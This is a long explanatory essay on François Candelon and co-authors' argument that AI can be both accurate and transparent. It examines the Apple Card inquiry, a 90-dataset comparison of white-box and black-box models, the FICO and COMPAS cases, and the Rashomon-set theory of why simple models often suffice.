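# François Candelon on explainable AI and whether accuracy must be traded for transparency

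## What the essay argues and what it advises companies to do

Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this concern, which is older than the field's name, to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with its own explanation component, and to the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski, who proposed in the 1980s that people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. Much of today's research takes complicated models as given and looks for ways to explain them. This approach reflects a common belief that complicated models predict better, so a company has to give up some accuracy to get a model people can read. The belief is usually called the accuracy-explainability trade-off.

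In May 2023, François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens disputed the idea that AI must give up accuracy to be transparent in a Harvard Business Review essay for managers, "AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent". INSEAD Knowledge, the business school INSEAD's online magazine, published an adaptation, "Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?", which sets out their reasoning and advice.

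Candelon was then a senior partner at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and global director of its think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, where he studied how traditional companies adopt AI. He has since moved to private equity. Seven2 (2024), a Paris firm formerly called Apax Partners, announced in July 2024 that he would lead its work on raising the value of the companies it owns. IPEM's speaker page on François Candelon, for a 2026 industry conference, still lists him in that post and adds an executive fellowship at Harvard. Evgeniou, a computer scientist by training, has been a professor at INSEAD since 2001. He has also advised the Henderson Institute, according to INSEAD's profile of Theodoros Evgeniou. Martens is a professor of data science at the University of Antwerp and works on interpretable machine learning. He has long experience as a consultant to banks and insurers, according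 to Antwerp Management School's profile of David Martens.

### Two ways to decide on a loan

The essay's vocabulary is easiest to follow through a bank that has to approve or reject loan applications. Suppose the bank keeps a table of past loans, one row per borrower, with columns for income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job, and a last column for whether the borrower repaid. Data in rows and columns like this is tabular data, as opposed to images, sound or text. From the table the bank might derive five rules for new applicants:

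1. Reject anyone who missed a payment in the past year.
2. Of the rest, reject anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income.
3. Of the rest, approve anyone who earns more than $60,000.
4. Of the rest, approve anyone with at least five years in the same job.
5. Reject everyone still left.

This list is a white-box model, a prediction model small and simple enough for a person to follow. A clerk could apply it by hand and tell a rejected applicant exactly which rule decided the outcome. A short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms would also qualify. Candelon and his coauthors, citing cognitive load theory, put the limit of human comprehension at about seven rules or nodes. A decision tree with four hundred branches is therefore not a white box, even though anyone can read a single branch.

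The bank could instead train a random forest on the same table. Training builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a different random sample of the past loans. Every tree returns "approve" or "reject" for a new applicant, and the majority answer becomes the decision. The method is accurate because the mistakes of individual trees tend to cancel out. But nobody can explain in a sentence why an applicant was rejected, because hundreds of trees with different columns and cut-offs contributed to the decision. A model too large or complicated for a person to follow is called a black-box model. Neural networks, some with billions of parameters, are the other familiar kind. The term can mislead because the bank may have full access to the model. Its staff could print out every tree in the forest and still not understand the decision.

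If the bank prefers the forest, it can still offer a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training to explain the model's decision. Some of these explain the result for a single applicant. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the result, and Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant whom the system would have accepted with $200 more income. Another popular method, SHAP, calculates how much each column contributed to the applicant's score. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) applied SHAP to a random forest for credit scoring. They point out that SHAP gives a weight to every column, and that there are often dozens or even hundreds of columns. They used the language model GPT-4 to turn the weights into a short narrative for lay readers.

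Other explanations cover the model as a whole. A surrogate model is a white-box model trained to copy the predictions of a black-box model. To build one, the bank runs the forest on its past applicants and fits a five-rule list to the forest's verdicts instead of the repayment records. If the list and the forest agree on 92 of 100 applicants, the list gives the opposite verdict on the other eight and so doesn't explain the forest's decisions about them. Even for the 92, the forest may have reached the same verdict for different reasons.

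### The Apple Card and the argument

The adaptation opens with the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued for Apple. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's. Wieczner and Morris (2019) reported in Fortune that her limit was $57.24. His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote in *About the Apple Card* that the couple shared all their financial accounts and that her credit score was higher than his. Company representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". After the tweets a manager raised her limit to match her husband's, again without any real explanation. The adaptation uses the episode to warn about organisations with little or no insight into how their AI tools reach decisions.

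The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated, and its findings only partly fit that warning. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and ran a regression analysis on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results for a protected group. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores and histories, and in some couples only one partner's name was on the mortgage.

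The regulator also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision for each person who had filed a discrimination complaint. Each time, the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, but the applicants had not been told them. The law required the bank to give reasons for a denial but not for a low credit limit, and the bank made cardholders wait six months to appeal. The regulator criticised customer service and transparency on these grounds. By then the bank had dropped the waiting period, and the card's website had begun to explain what data went into a decision.

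The Apple Card case is weak evidence for white-box models. The regulator referred to a "complex underwriting model" without specifying its type, but the bank could explain the model's results when an official asked. A five-rule list would not have helped Jamie Heinemeier Hansson understand the decision if the person on the telephone could not see the rules. The regulator did not need a readable model to look for bias, because it compared outcomes across applicants, which works as well on a random forest as on a short list of rules. It also reported that ordinary credit data carry the effects of past discrimination, and a white-box model built on such data would carry them too. The case is better evidence about trust, because decisions that nobody explained to customers led to a public scandal and a long inquiry, although the regulator found no breach of fair lending law.

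Many organisations invest in AI tools they cannot explain because they assume such tools are intrinsically superior. Candelon and his co-authors argue that this assumption is often wrong. In their own study with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, a white box could replace a black box without loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 datasets. They add two cases, one on loan defaults and one on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict future arrests. A company that chooses a black box by default may therefore take on the drawbacks of opacity without gaining accuracy. Executives name the lack of explainability among their most common worries about AI, users trust opaque products less and are less willing to use them, and developers find it harder to improve a model, or to reduce its biases, when they do not understand it.

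Preferring the transparent model is hard to fault when both kinds are equally accurate, since any disadvantage of opacity, however small, is then enough to decide the choice. When the black box is slightly more accurate, a company has to weigh that gain against a loss of trust, and the essay gives no way to compare the two. The advice therefore depends heavily on how often black boxes are more accurate, and by how much. *Tell Me a Story!*, a September 2023 paper by Martens, Evgeniou and colleagues, attributes the predominance of black-box models to "their typically higher accuracy". This is consistent with the essay if the typical lead is tiny, but telling managers that transparency usually means a small loss of accuracy is different from telling them that it means none.

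### The advice

The essay first recommends that a company try a white box before anything else and use its performance as the benchmark for a black box. If the difference is insignificant, the company should use the white box. Our imaginary bank would set aside some past loans, build both models on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside loans each model judges correctly. This takes little work and replaces an assumption with a measurement, which is probably the most useful thing in the essay. What counts as "insignificant" remains open, though. If the rules get 84 percent right and the forest 85, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would make about a thousand more mistakes a year with the rules.

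The essay next advises companies to consider their data. Simple models tend to perform well when data is noisy, meaning full of errors or meaningless information. A very flexible model can fit accidents in past records that will not recur, while a model with only five rules can fit few of them. In the essay's example from finance, analysts at Morgan Stanley found that simple rules worked well on highly noisy data. One rule was to buy shares in companies that are undervalued, have recently done badly and are not too large.

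The type of data also matters. The authors concede that black boxes may be superior for images, audio and video, for instance in judging the security risk of air cargo from pictures. For face recognition, the vision systems of self-driving cars, diagnosis from medical images, the detection of toxic content and generative tools such as ChatGPT and DALL-E, a black box may sometimes be "the only feasible option". Rules can work in the loan example because income and missed payments each mean something on their own. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a list of seven rules about pixels will not find a tumour. The essay's claim therefore applies to tabular data, which banks, insurers and hospitals use for many of their predictions, but not to the systems that most people now call AI.

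The authors say the company should then ask how much its users need to see that a decision was fair. For hiring, allocating donor organs and legal decisions, they recommend simple rule-based systems because they think these lower the risk to the organisation and to the people concerned. As an example of the danger, they cite a Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud, whose use they say ended in 2018 after critics called it a "large and non-transparent black hole". The description resembles SyRI, a government program that predicted how likely people were to commit tax or benefits fraud. If they meant SyRI, the date is wrong, because in February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020). The court's summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human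 Rights*, calls the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". But the judges were ruling on the right to private life, and a more readable model might not have satisfied them if the program still combined so much personal data.

The essay also argues that white-box models are the only option where the law requires an organisation to explain its decisions. That is a strong claim, because Goldman Sachs was able to list for a regulator the reasons behind decisions made with a model the regulator called complex.

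The remaining criterion is the organisation's own experience. Employees of less digitally developed companies tend to understand AI less and trust it less, so the essay recommends that these companies start with white-box models and move to complex ones once teams are used to the tools. This is a little inconsistent with the rest of the advice, because if simple models usually do as well, a bank has no general reason to replace them. The recommendation makes most sense for companies that expect to work with images or text later.

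For companies that keep a black box anyway, Candelon and his co-authors suggest building a "white box proxy", a surrogate model that explains approximately how the black box decides. They expect this to build trust, reduce biases, encourage adoption and help developers. Martens and Evgeniou are much more wary of explanations in general in a later paper with fifteen others. They warn that an explanation can be unfaithful to the model, as when a bank cites an applicant's stable employment although the model never used it. An explanation can also be cherry-picked. A bank might tell a woman that more income and a longer job tenure would have got her the loan, but not that being a man would have done so too. Plausible explanations may then give people an illusion of understanding and lead them to follow bad advice from the system. A surrogate carries the same risks, and a bank that builds one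 should at least check how often it agrees with the black box before showing it to anyone.

When even a proxy is not feasible, the essay advises managers to talk openly about the model inside and outside the company and to acknowledge its risks. *Society won’t trust A.I. until business earns that trust* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), published in Fortune a year earlier, made a broader version of this case. It argued that a company needs a "social license" for AI, a notion borrowed from mining. Stakeholders such as customers, employees and citizens grant this form of acceptance to a company that behaves in a trustworthy way, and they can withdraw it. The license rests on fairness and transparency, on a benefit that stakeholders also recognise, and on trust that the company will answer for what its algorithms do.

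Their opening example was the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic, which worked as intended but failed in the United States because people did not trust companies and governments with their data. A white-box model would not have solved that problem, so explaining the AI's inner workings was only one of the article's five steps. Others included disclosing risks and planning for the effects on jobs. For help with explanation, Candelon and colleagues pointed companies to research partners and to the Explainable AI program at DARPA, the American defence research agency, where scientists were developing models that would provide explanations with no loss of accuracy. By 2023, Candelon and his new co-authors were telling managers that a short list of rules was already good enough for many of their predictions.

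## The comparison of 90 datasets behind the 70% figure

The essay's figure of almost 70 percent comes from "The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility", which Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou published in the Journal of Big Data in 2022. Goethals later made the study a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024). The paper defines the cost of comprehensibility as the difference in performance between the best black box and the best white box on the same dataset. The seven earlier benchmarks it reviews compared many prediction methods, but none measured this difference.

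### How the study worked

The comparison covered all 90 datasets with two possible outcomes from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of tabular data. The smallest has 32 rows and the largest 48,842. Many hold credit applications or medical records, and some are artificial.

The researchers trained every model on 75 percent of each dataset's rows and tested it on the other 25 percent. The white boxes were a decision tree, a logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted columns and turns the sum into a probability) and RIPPER, a program that learns a list of rules one at a time. Each could have at most seven elements, meaning nodes, coefficients or rules. The black boxes were a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer and a support vector machine, which here separates the two outcomes with a curved boundary. They also trained the tree, the regression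 and RIPPER without a size limit, and counted any resulting model with more than 50 elements as a black box. They left out models with 8 to 50 elements because whether people can follow those depends on the people and the task.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives it identifies. Suppose 100 borrowers will default, and a model flags 80 people, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

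For each dataset the authors then took the best black box and the best white box and calculated a relative gap:

relative gap = (F1 of best black box − F1 of best white box) / the higher of the two scores

If the black box scores 0.90 and the white box 0.88, the gap is 0.02/0.90, or about 2 percent. If the white box scores 0.45, the gap is 0.45/0.90, or 50 percent. A bank would probably choose the readable model in the first case but not in the second, yet both datasets count equally as wins for the black box. A negative gap means the white box did better.

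### What the authors found

The best black box beat the best white box on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89 percent). On the other 28, the white box did at least as well. In a separate test on the rankings of the individual methods, the three black boxes (the forest, the neural network and the support vector machine) each did significantly better than the three small white-box models.

The size of the gap surprised the authors more. When they ordered the datasets from the most negative gap to the most positive, the curve was S-shaped, with a long, fairly flat middle. The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box was much more accurate on a few, and the white box was on a few others.

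A later benchmark on the same collection, *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?* (2024), closely examines one dataset where a random forest far outperforms a transparent model. The dataset, parity5+5, is also among the 90. It is apparently artificial, with ten yes-or-no columns, and the outcome is 1 whenever an even number of five particular columns contain a 1. Knowing four of the five doesn't help predict the outcome, so a decision tree needs 32 endpoints, one for each combination, to get every case right. A tree with seven is almost useless. But the rule fits in one sentence, which the researchers worked out after they used the forest to identify the five columns that mattered. So a large gap can occur because small models can't express a pattern, even if people can understand it.

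The comparison also included surrogate models, which are white boxes trained to copy a black box, and used them to make predictions. This can help because a black box may smooth out accidents in the data. For example, a borrower with an excellent record might default after a car crash. The data would record a default, but a black box would probably predict repayment, and a rule list trained on that prediction would not be skewed by the crash. On average, the surrogates did slightly better than white boxes trained directly on the data. The improvement came from the datasets where a black box outperformed the white boxes; on the others there was no significant difference.

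Some of that improvement may come from the set-up. The best surrogate was chosen from five methods, the three small models plus two others, while the best ordinary white box was chosen from three, and having more candidates raises the chance of a good score. A company that uses a surrogate this way also has to build the black box first.

The authors also calculated about 70 properties of each dataset and ran a regression to find which ones go with a large gap. The gap tended to be larger where no single weighted sum of the columns could separate the two outcomes well, which makes sense because small models can only draw simple boundaries. It tended to be smaller where the data contained more noise. With 70 candidates, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by luck. The noise result is much too strong to be luck when the measure is F1, but it only just passes when the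 measure is accuracy. The reverse is true of the separability result, which is stronger on accuracy.

The authors drew three guidelines from this. The first is to start with white boxes. The second is to train black boxes as well if the application can give up some comprehensibility for performance, and if "the level of noise is high and the data requires complex modeling". The third is to try a surrogate if the black box then performs much better.

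The guideline's condition about noise contradicts the regression, in which noisier data went with a smaller accuracy gap between black-box and simple models. The authors suggest that black boxes may pick up more of the noise. Goethals's thesis cites earlier work in which complex models did better on cleaner data, but leaves the guideline unchanged. A company should follow the regression here, as the 2023 essay does when it recommends simple models for noisy data.

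### "Almost 70 percent"

In 2023 the essay's authors described the study very differently. According to the adaptation in INSEAD Knowledge, a white box "could be used without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70 percent of the datasets, and in the closing paragraph, simple models are said to perform "just as well" as black boxes in the majority of cases. Taken literally, these claims conflict with the study, where the white box did at least as well as the black box on 28 of 90 datasets, or 31 percent.

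The 70% figure looks like the study's 68.89 percent with the winner reversed. The black box won on that share of the datasets, and the chapter gives no other share.

One could also defend the sentence by counting a small loss as no loss. Getting from 28 datasets to 62 would require treating 34 of the 62 black-box wins as negligible. That is quite plausible, since the authors describe the gap as small on most datasets. But they never say how small a gap must be to count as negligible, and they don't report how many datasets fall below any such threshold. It would also be a coincidence if that number came out at almost exactly the same percentage as the black box's wins.

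Perhaps "accuracy" means the share of correct predictions, not F1. The choice can matter a lot. In a group of 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 98 percent accurate but has an F1 score of zero. A model that finds ten of the ill patients and raises no false alarms is 99 percent accurate and has an F1 score of 0.67. The relative gap between the two models is about 1 percent on accuracy and 100 percent on F1. If the comparison used accuracy, more of the black box's wins might therefore look negligible, and ties should be more common on small test sets.

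The accuracy results in the thesis's appendix don't support the claim either. Goethals reports that they are all in line with the F1 results. The three main black boxes are again significantly better than the three white boxes, and the gaps again form an S-shaped curve. The appendix doesn't give the share of datasets on which each type of model performed better. That share could in principle differ from 69 percent, but a complete reversal would be hard to reconcile with those rankings.

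The surrogate results don't provide the missing number either. The gap between the best black box and the best surrogate was only slightly smaller than the gap for ordinary white boxes, and the authors don't report the share of datasets on which a surrogate matched the best black box.

The thesis appeared a year after the essay and keeps the original result that the trade-off exists for "most (69%)" of the datasets and is usually small. In the conclusion, Goethals writes that black boxes perform better on average, though often only marginally, and recommends white boxes where transparency is critical. Martens supervised the thesis, and Evgeniou sat on the examination committee. The adaptation does not include a correction.

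The published record therefore supports only the more modest claim that the best black box won on 69 percent of the datasets, usually by a small margin. The essay's "no loss on almost 70 percent" holds only if losses below some threshold don't count, and nobody has stated that threshold. The adaptation also calls the datasets "representative", but the thesis says the authors don't know whether they are.

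The mistake matters little to a company that trains both kinds of model, because it will see the difference in accuracy for itself. It matters more to a manager who reads the essay and decides not to try a black box. That manager should expect to lose some accuracy more often than not, and a great deal on a few problems.

### Is the comparison fair?

The black boxes may have won more often because there were more of them, up to six against three white boxes, although there were often fewer than six. The authors picked the best of each group on the same test rows they used for the final comparison. If all nine models were equally good and the differences were due to chance, the winner would come from the group of six two thirds of the time, which is close to the observed 69 percent. But an unlimited logistic regression, for instance, could exceed 50 coefficients and so count as a black box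 only on the nine datasets with more than 50 columns.

Goethals reports a check that largely removes this worry. When the authors chose each side's best model by cross-validation, which doesn't use the test rows, the black box still won on 68.89 percent of the datasets, or 62 of the 90. Luck alone would now give each side about half, and the chance of getting 62 or more heads in 90 coin tosses is less than one in a thousand, so the black boxes' lead across the collection is very unlikely to be an accident.

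The result on any single dataset is much less certain. Thirty-one of the 90 have fewer than 300 rows, which leaves fewer than 75 for the test. The smallest leaves eight, so one more correct prediction raises accuracy by 12.5 points. Many of the small gaps, in either direction, may be due to one or two rows. Some of the 90 datasets are also probably duplicates. At least eight pairs in the thesis's list, such as "pima" and "diabetes", have the same number of rows and columns and the same class balance.

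The choice of white-box models put them at a disadvantage. The limit of seven elements is strict, since a loan officer could surely follow a list of ten rules. The study also leaves out generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. A bank that used one could show an applicant how far income, debts and every other input had moved the score. A model with thirty inputs would have thirty curves, well over the limit of seven elements, but people can read them one at a time.

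But the study also left out one of the strongest black boxes, gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A random forest builds its trees independently. Three of the seven benchmarks the authors reviewed included boosting, and it came first in one of them. A boosted model would probably have added to the black boxes' wins or widened some of their leads. We can't tell from this study whether additive models would have closed more gaps than boosting would have opened.

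### What later comparisons add

The 2024 benchmark with the parity dataset did include XGBoost, a popular boosting program. The researchers were testing their own transparent method, the sparsity-ranked lasso. An ordinary lasso predicts with a weighted sum of columns and drops those that add little. Their version can also include squares and products of columns, but these need stronger evidence to be included. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every positive case is ranked above every negative one. The table gives the 2024 preprint's results for the datasets with two possible outcomes.

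| Method | Average AUC | Best or tied for best | Within 5% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-ranked lasso (transparent) | 0.859 | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Lasso (transparent) | 0.824 | 22.7% | 65.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.853 | 39.4% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 0.851 | 37.9% | 69.7% |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 27.3% | 56.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.733 | 6.1% | 18.2% |

The transparent method came within 5 percent of the best method more often than any black box did, and its average did not differ significantly from those of XGBoost and the random forest. The researchers also add the two transparent methods' shares of best results to get 57.5 percent. That sum is misleading because the shares for all methods add up to well over 100 percent, so the researchers must have counted ties more than once.

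These results look better for transparency than the 2022 study's partly because the definition of transparency is looser. The new lasso isn't limited to seven terms, and a formula with many products of columns isn't easy to read. The researchers also ran the black boxes with the default settings of common software, and they expect newer algorithms to do better. They left out datasets with at least 10,000 rows or more than 50 input columns, where black boxes are said to do best. Still, the benchmark makes it plausible that the 2022 study's strict size limit accounts for part of the gap.

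Additive models offer another way past that limit. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider a comparison of these models by Kruschel and colleagues strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, but note that it covers a narrow set of datasets and few other kinds of readable model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small, but fall behind where the outcome depends on many columns in combination. The parity dataset is an extreme case, because no column in it has any effect of its own to draw as a curve. Boosted trees are a harder comparison, since they generally beat neural networks on tabular data.

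Black boxes have also kept improving. Neither the 2022 study nor the 2024 benchmark includes tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The accuracy gap between a seven-rule list and today's strongest black box may therefore be larger than in either comparison.

Billa and colleagues also tested whether a dataset's properties can predict which interpretable method will suit it. They ran sixteen methods on 216 datasets from the Penn collection, leaving out the artificial ones, and measured properties such as size, class balance and how nearly linear the problem is. These properties were a reliable guide when the task was to predict a number, and additive models were among the strongest methods. For choices between two outcomes, such as loan decisions, the properties gave no useful guidance and no method was consistently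 ahead.

This is a reason to doubt the earlier authors' hope that a regulator could use a few simple facts about the data to judge how much accuracy a white box would likely lose. It doesn't directly refute their 2022 regression, because Billa and colleagues compared readable models with each other and not with black boxes. But the earlier authors fitted that regression to the 90 datasets and didn't test whether it could predict the accuracy gap on a new one.

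## Single cases and the theory of why simple models can suffice

Candelon and his co-authors add two cases to their comparison of datasets, one on loan defaults and one on COMPAS. In both, a simple model did about as well as a complicated one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worked on simple models for both problems. She and her colleagues have also developed a theory of why such models should often exist.

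### The loan model

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to predict loan defaults and explain the predictions. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 columns of credit-report data. Researchers had to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, as about half did.

In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain why Rudin's team didn't build a black box. Each column in the data already meant something to a person, and they argue that most methods perform almost equally well on such data after a little preparation. So the team focused on making the model readable.

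Their model assigns points of risk based on the values in an applicant's data. In the column for an outside estimate of creditworthiness, for example, a value below 64 adds 1.799 points, a value from 71 to 75 adds 0.269, and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The team sorted the 23 columns into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history. The points in each group give a probability of default based on that group alone, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final one. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2 percent, missed payments contributed most, followed closely by length of credit history. The team also made sure that a better value in a column such as the outside estimate could never raise the predicted risk.

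In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with many others, averaging accuracy over ten test sets. They trained the other models twice, once on the original columns and once on columns cut into bands like those above.

| Model | Original columns | Banded columns |
|---|---|---|
| The team's points model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% |
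| Neural network (two layers) | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much, since results varied by about two points from one test set to the next. Cutting the columns into bands improved XGBoost's result by more than the gap between XGBoost and the points model. The random forest's result is odd, because a forest usually beats a single tree, so the team may not have got the best performance from every black box. Even so, a black box seems unlikely to do much better here. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the simple model was just under 1 percent behind an equivalent black box, which is slightly less favourable to the simple model than the published table.

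The points model is hardly a white box in the essay's sense, though, because it has ten groups and dozens of point values. A person can check each step but can't keep the whole model in mind. The decision tree is closer to what the essay recommends, but it was 2.6 points less accurate than the points model.

### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS is a commercial product that gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. ProPublica published the scores and later records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers have since used these data to test simpler models.

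Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that searches for the best short list of rules. It counts each list's errors, adds a penalty for every rule, and discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best list so far. When it finishes, no list built from the same conditions can have a better score on the training data. A typical result for Broward County was:

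1. Predict a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Of the rest, predict one for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior convictions.
3. Of the rest, predict one for anyone with more than three prior convictions.
4. Predict no new charge for everyone else.

On 6,907 defendants, lists like this were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent, if a COMPAS score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. Neither figure is impressive, since a model that always predicted no new charge would have been right 54 percent of the time. An even shorter list, with only age and prior convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

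Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar result with logistic regression on the full set of 7,214 defendants. Their model with seven inputs was 66.6 percent accurate, against 65.4 percent for COMPAS. A version with only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost the same as COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. Candelon and his co-authors are referring to this comparison when they describe COMPAS as a complex black box that a two-factor model can match.

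COMPAS's formula is secret, but that does not make it complex. In Quanta Magazine's *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand* (2023), Rudin uses "black box" both for models "too complicated for any human to understand" and for proprietary ones. The essay's argument about accuracy concerns only the complicated kind. The maker of COMPAS, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 inputs critics often cite describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, likewise write in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records, such as drug use or employment, contribute to the overall risk score.

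Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula. The official documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and a few subscores. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, but the researchers found that they drop faster with each year of age among the young than among the old. They took this as a sign that outsiders can't trust descriptions of a secret model. Their best guess is that COMPAS is a generalised additive model, which people could read if the company published it.

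So a tie with COMPAS may only show that one simple model can match another. Better evidence comes from a part of Angelino and colleagues' experiment that the essay leaves out. They also tested random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on the same defendants, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between any of the methods. This comparison with real black boxes supports the essay's point about this dataset.

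The FICO and COMPAS cases don't show how often a simple model works as well elsewhere. People cite them because the simple model worked, just as one could pick the parity dataset to show that a small tree is useless. Even Angelino and colleagues got a mixed result when predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they searched. Logistic regression, support vector machines and boosted trees found more of the weapons than the rule lists did, but they also raised more false alarms. The two successes refute the claim that a black box is always more accurate. The evidence on frequency comes from the 90 datasets, where the black box usually had a small lead.

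Accuracy is also a crude measure when the outcome is rare, as with the 20 ill patients in 1,000. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied another group of offenders, of whom only 9 percent returned to prison. When the researchers gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, such as employment and substance use, its accuracy barely changed but it became better at ranking people by risk. That ranking would matter to a court or probation service deciding whom to supervise most closely. This supports using more information than age and convictions, but not necessarily using a black box, since logistic regression is a fairly simple method.

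### Why a simple model may exist

The theory starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that, for many problems, a large number of quite different models have nearly the lowest possible error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and researchers now call the group of nearly best models the Rashomon set. According to the summary in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), Lesia Semenova, Rudin and their co-authors showed that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain interpretable models.

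The reasoning is that the more models come close to the best in accuracy, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Suppose a bank could choose among a million models, of which 1,000 are simple and scattered at random. If 50,000 models are nearly as accurate as the best, about 50 of those will be simple. If only 20 are nearly as accurate, the chance that any of them is simple is about 2 percent.

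Noise in the outcomes also helps explain why simple models can suffice. In a hypothetical set of loans, income and debts determine who ought to repay, but luck then reverses 30 percent of the outcomes at random, as when a sound borrower loses a job or a reckless one inherits money. Even a model that captures the underlying pattern perfectly will be right about only 70 percent of new borrowers in the long run. If a five-rule list is right about 68 percent, a black box using the same columns can gain at most two points.

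The arithmetic also shows how noise shrinks the gap. A list that agrees with the underlying pattern for 95 percent of borrowers would be five points behind a perfect model if there were no luck. With luck, it is right about 70 percent of the borrowers for whom it has the pattern right and 30 percent of the others:

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%

The gap has shrunk from five points to two. On a test set of about 700 people, the size Angelino and colleagues used, chance alone shifts a result like this by nearly two points, so the list and the perfect model would be hard to tell apart.

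Semenova, Rudin and their co-authors later described another way noise favours simple models. When analysts see a flexible model do badly on new cases because of noise, they switch to a more restricted type of model. Within that smaller set, a larger share of the models is close to the best. This fits the 2022 finding that noisier datasets had smaller accuracy gaps.

How much the theory helps a company depends on whether its assumptions hold. The Rashomon set has to be large, which is difficult to check when there are too many possible models to list. The simple models also have to be spread out so that some are close to the good complicated ones. This assumption fails for the parity data, where no small tree is close to a good complicated model. Someone also has to decide how close to the best counts as "nearly as accurate", which is the same unanswered question as how small a loss is insignificant.

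Even when a simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Angelino and colleagues could search exhaustively because they had only a handful of columns, and the search slows sharply as the lists get longer. A bank also usually can't tell how much of its error is luck. The 30 percent in the example is luck only if the bank's data are limited to income and debts. A column on job security might predict some of those reversals, which would raise the ceiling on accuracy for simple and complicated models alike.

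### Rudin's stronger claim, and images and text

The essay allows companies to keep a black box that performs better. Rudin is stricter and wants no black box in any high-stakes decision "unless there is no equally accurate interpretable model", according to IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. A bank, for example, would have to look for an equally accurate readable model and fail to find one before it could use a random forest. But Rudin and her colleagues think that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or where a person can easily check the result.

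Rudin and her colleagues also call the choice between accuracy and interpretability "a false dichotomy", partly because a readable model helps people find mistakes in the data. A bank that sees that its model scores missed payments favorably will suspect a coding error, and correcting it will make the model more accurate. That is plausible, but comparisons like the one on 90 datasets can't test it, because nobody cleans the data between models.

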